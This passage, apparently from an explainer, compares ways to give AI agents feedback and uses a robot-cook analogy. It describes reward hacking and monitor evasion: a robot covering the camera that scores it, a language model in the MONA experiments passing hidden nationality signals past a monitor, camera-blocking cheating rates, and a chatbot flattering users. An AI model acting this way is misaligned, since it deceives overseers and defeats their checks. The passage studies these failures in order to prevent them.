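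Some recordings are also poor examples. The *BEDD* dataset contains 361 hours of demonstrations, 95 percent of which count as successful. A demonstration is successful if the player ended the attempt deliberately, without dying or running out of time, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the waterfalls were beautiful.

Some researchers combine demonstrations with other feedback. For example, *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used one video and 350 human annotations to teach a simulated robot to backflip. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes a method that assumes people's trajectories are always better than the agent's. This produces many comparisons without anyone having to label them, but the agent can never be ranked above the people it learns from, even when it surpasses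 them.

NotYourRL, the third-placed team in 2021, used a similar shortcut because it had run out of time to ask people. It automatically ranked people's clips above the agent's, and the agent's above random play. Its reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on every task, but training on that reward didn't visibly improve the agent. The model may have learned to recognise how people move in the game without learning what makes a good waterfall.

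### Approving each step

A person can approve or reject each step as the agent takes it, instead of judging a whole clip. When a baker says "fold it once more", she uses her tacit knowledge without having to explain it. Step feedback also suits process constraints, because the host can object to the dirty board when it matters.

How the agent uses such feedback depends on how far ahead it is trained to look. Suppose a robot cook can either put a chicken in the oven or hang an apron over the camera that scores its dinners. Neither act earns points immediately, but roasting the chicken will earn 1 point later, and covering the camera will let the robot collect 2 points for the same dish. Ordinary reinforcement learning would therefore favour covering the camera. The host could penalise this, but only if she realised why the robot had hung the apron there.

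Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval, a prediction of how useful the action will be later. No reward from later steps enters the calculation. If the host gives 1 point of approval for starting the chicken and none for hanging up an apron, the robot starts the chicken. She doesn't have to understand the trick. It is enough that she sees no reason to approve of its first step.

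The same change removes the robot's reason for not washing the board, which was that washing delayed its reward. If the host approves of washing more than of chopping, the robot washes. But if she didn't see the chicken, she may approve of the wrong step.

In one of the paper's experiments, a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass nationality along without triggering the monitor. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on an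 application greatly reduced the model's performance. Under MONA, the model did about as well as a model could without knowing nationality, and the same change made little difference.

The method works only if approval doesn't depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewrite by letting a fixed model make the loan decision and checking the result, the hidden signals returned. The overseer therefore has to judge each step by whether it seems useful, before seeing its result, and each step must be small enough to judge accurately.

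The method still has several weaknesses. A single step can exploit the overseer, for example when a chatbot tells a user what he wants to hear. The agent also loses good ideas that the overseer can't recognise in advance. A host who had to approve every new soup might reject the strange one that would have led to the cook's best dishes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, because it may reduce performance and the risks it addresses were still limited.

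Having a person approve every step also takes a lot of time. If a dinner has 200 steps and each takes five seconds to judge, a thousand practice dinners require about 278 hours. Designers will want to train a model to give the approval, and nobody yet knows how well this works. Heath (2026) tried it in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using one of the original experiments, in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original results, ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 91.5 percent of attempts, while MONA with ideal approval produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent. With the best learned approval, Heath saw no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This is little evidence about safety, because Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and an agent that has barely learned to push a box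 probably hasn't learned to cheat either.

### Judgments people make anyway

An agent can learn from judgments that people constantly make for reasons other than training a machine, such as when they order a dish again, decline an invitation, or cast votes like those that Spangher and colleagues collected. These judgments take the designer little effort to obtain and reflect standards that people may be unable to state.

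People only have to keep choosing as they normally would, but the designer has the harder job of working out what each choice reflects. A guest may accept an invitation for the food, the company or the short walk home, and the number of votes a story gets depends partly on when it was posted.

The record also leaves out people who stopped choosing. Suppose six of ten regular guests love spicy food and four hate it. After a few spicy dinners, the four stop coming. The remaining guests all like the food, so a robot that learns from guests' reactions will learn that everyone likes spicy food. The hosts could correct this by asking the four why they left, but then they would be collecting feedback again.

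An agent can exploit everyday judgments as easily as any other reward. Critics say online recommendation systems already do this, and blame them for promoting extremism and polarisation, though others dispute this. Shah and colleagues propose training such systems on what people *predict* would improve a user's well-being. This replaces a quick reaction with a more considered judgment, but it requires people to make good predictions about somebody else's life. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people may reasonably disagree about well-being, and that the method can only match a particular person's predictions.

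### Leaving the last word to people

Perhaps an agent doesn't need to learn the whole goal if a person makes the final decision. The cook could propose ten menus and let the hosts choose. If each menu independently had a one-in-five chance of pleasing them, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one did. This approach is especially useful for open-ended tasks because the hosts could choose by this year's standards, not the ones they held when the cook was trained.

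A person's final judgment is still fallible. Suppose one lump of dough in five is right, and the baker's verdict matches her settled opinion 90 percent of the time. Only 69 percent of the lumps she accepts will be right, because bad lumps outnumber good ones four to one. If she checks each lump twice and accepts only those that pass both times, the share rises to 95 percent, provided her errors on the two checks are independent, but she will also reject 19 percent of the good lumps.

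Checking more often doesn't help when nobody can see the mistake, as with the finished salad or the robot's false grasp. For mistakes that are hidden or can't be undone, the decision has to come before the action. For instance, the robot could ask before cutting anything on a board it can't confirm is clean.

An agent that can ask questions also needs to know when to ask them. In an example from Shah and colleagues' proposal, Alice tells an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, without realising that she then couldn't pay her rent. A human assistant would point this out before buying it. Nobody can list every such situation in advance, so Shah and colleagues suggest that the AI assistant should learn to ask whenever a human assistant would.

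An agent can also ask people when it is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Models that have learned from the same misled raters may also agree on a wrong answer, and then the agent won't ask when it most needs to.

A choice stays outside the agent's training only if nobody uses it as training data. If the hosts' menu choices become the cook's reward, the cook has a reason to write menus that win the vote, for example by giving dull dishes attractive names. The hosts could guard against this by tasting the food before they choose, but that takes more time.

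Leaving the decision to people therefore makes most sense when they can see what matters, have time to look, and can reverse a mistake. The menu meets these conditions fairly well, but the salad doesn't. The table below applies the same reasoning to each signal for each of the hosts' five goals. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence above, since no experiment has compared all these signals on all these kinds of goal.

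| Goal | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Step approval | Everyday judgments | Person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dish on the table (end state) | Work, but a simple test of success is cheaper | Work if the robot can copy the movements | Works, but slow | Add little | Easy |
| No salad from a soiled board (process constraint) | Work only if raters see the whole history | Show the washing, but not that it matters | Works if the overseer saw the chicken | Poor, since guests can't taste the difference | Too late once the salad is made |
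| Dough that feels right (tacit standard) | Work well if the robot can sense what she feels | Miss how hard she presses | Works while she is there | Sales also reflect price and habit | Works, apart from her slips |
| A welcoming table (taste and norms) | Work for one household, but blur disagreement | Show one host's habits | Requires foreseeing how guests will react | Useful, but miss guests who left | Works if the hosts know their guests |
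| A menu that develops (open-ended task) | Capture only current taste | Show only past menus | May reject odd dishes that pay off later | Go out of date | Works best, since the hosts can change their minds |
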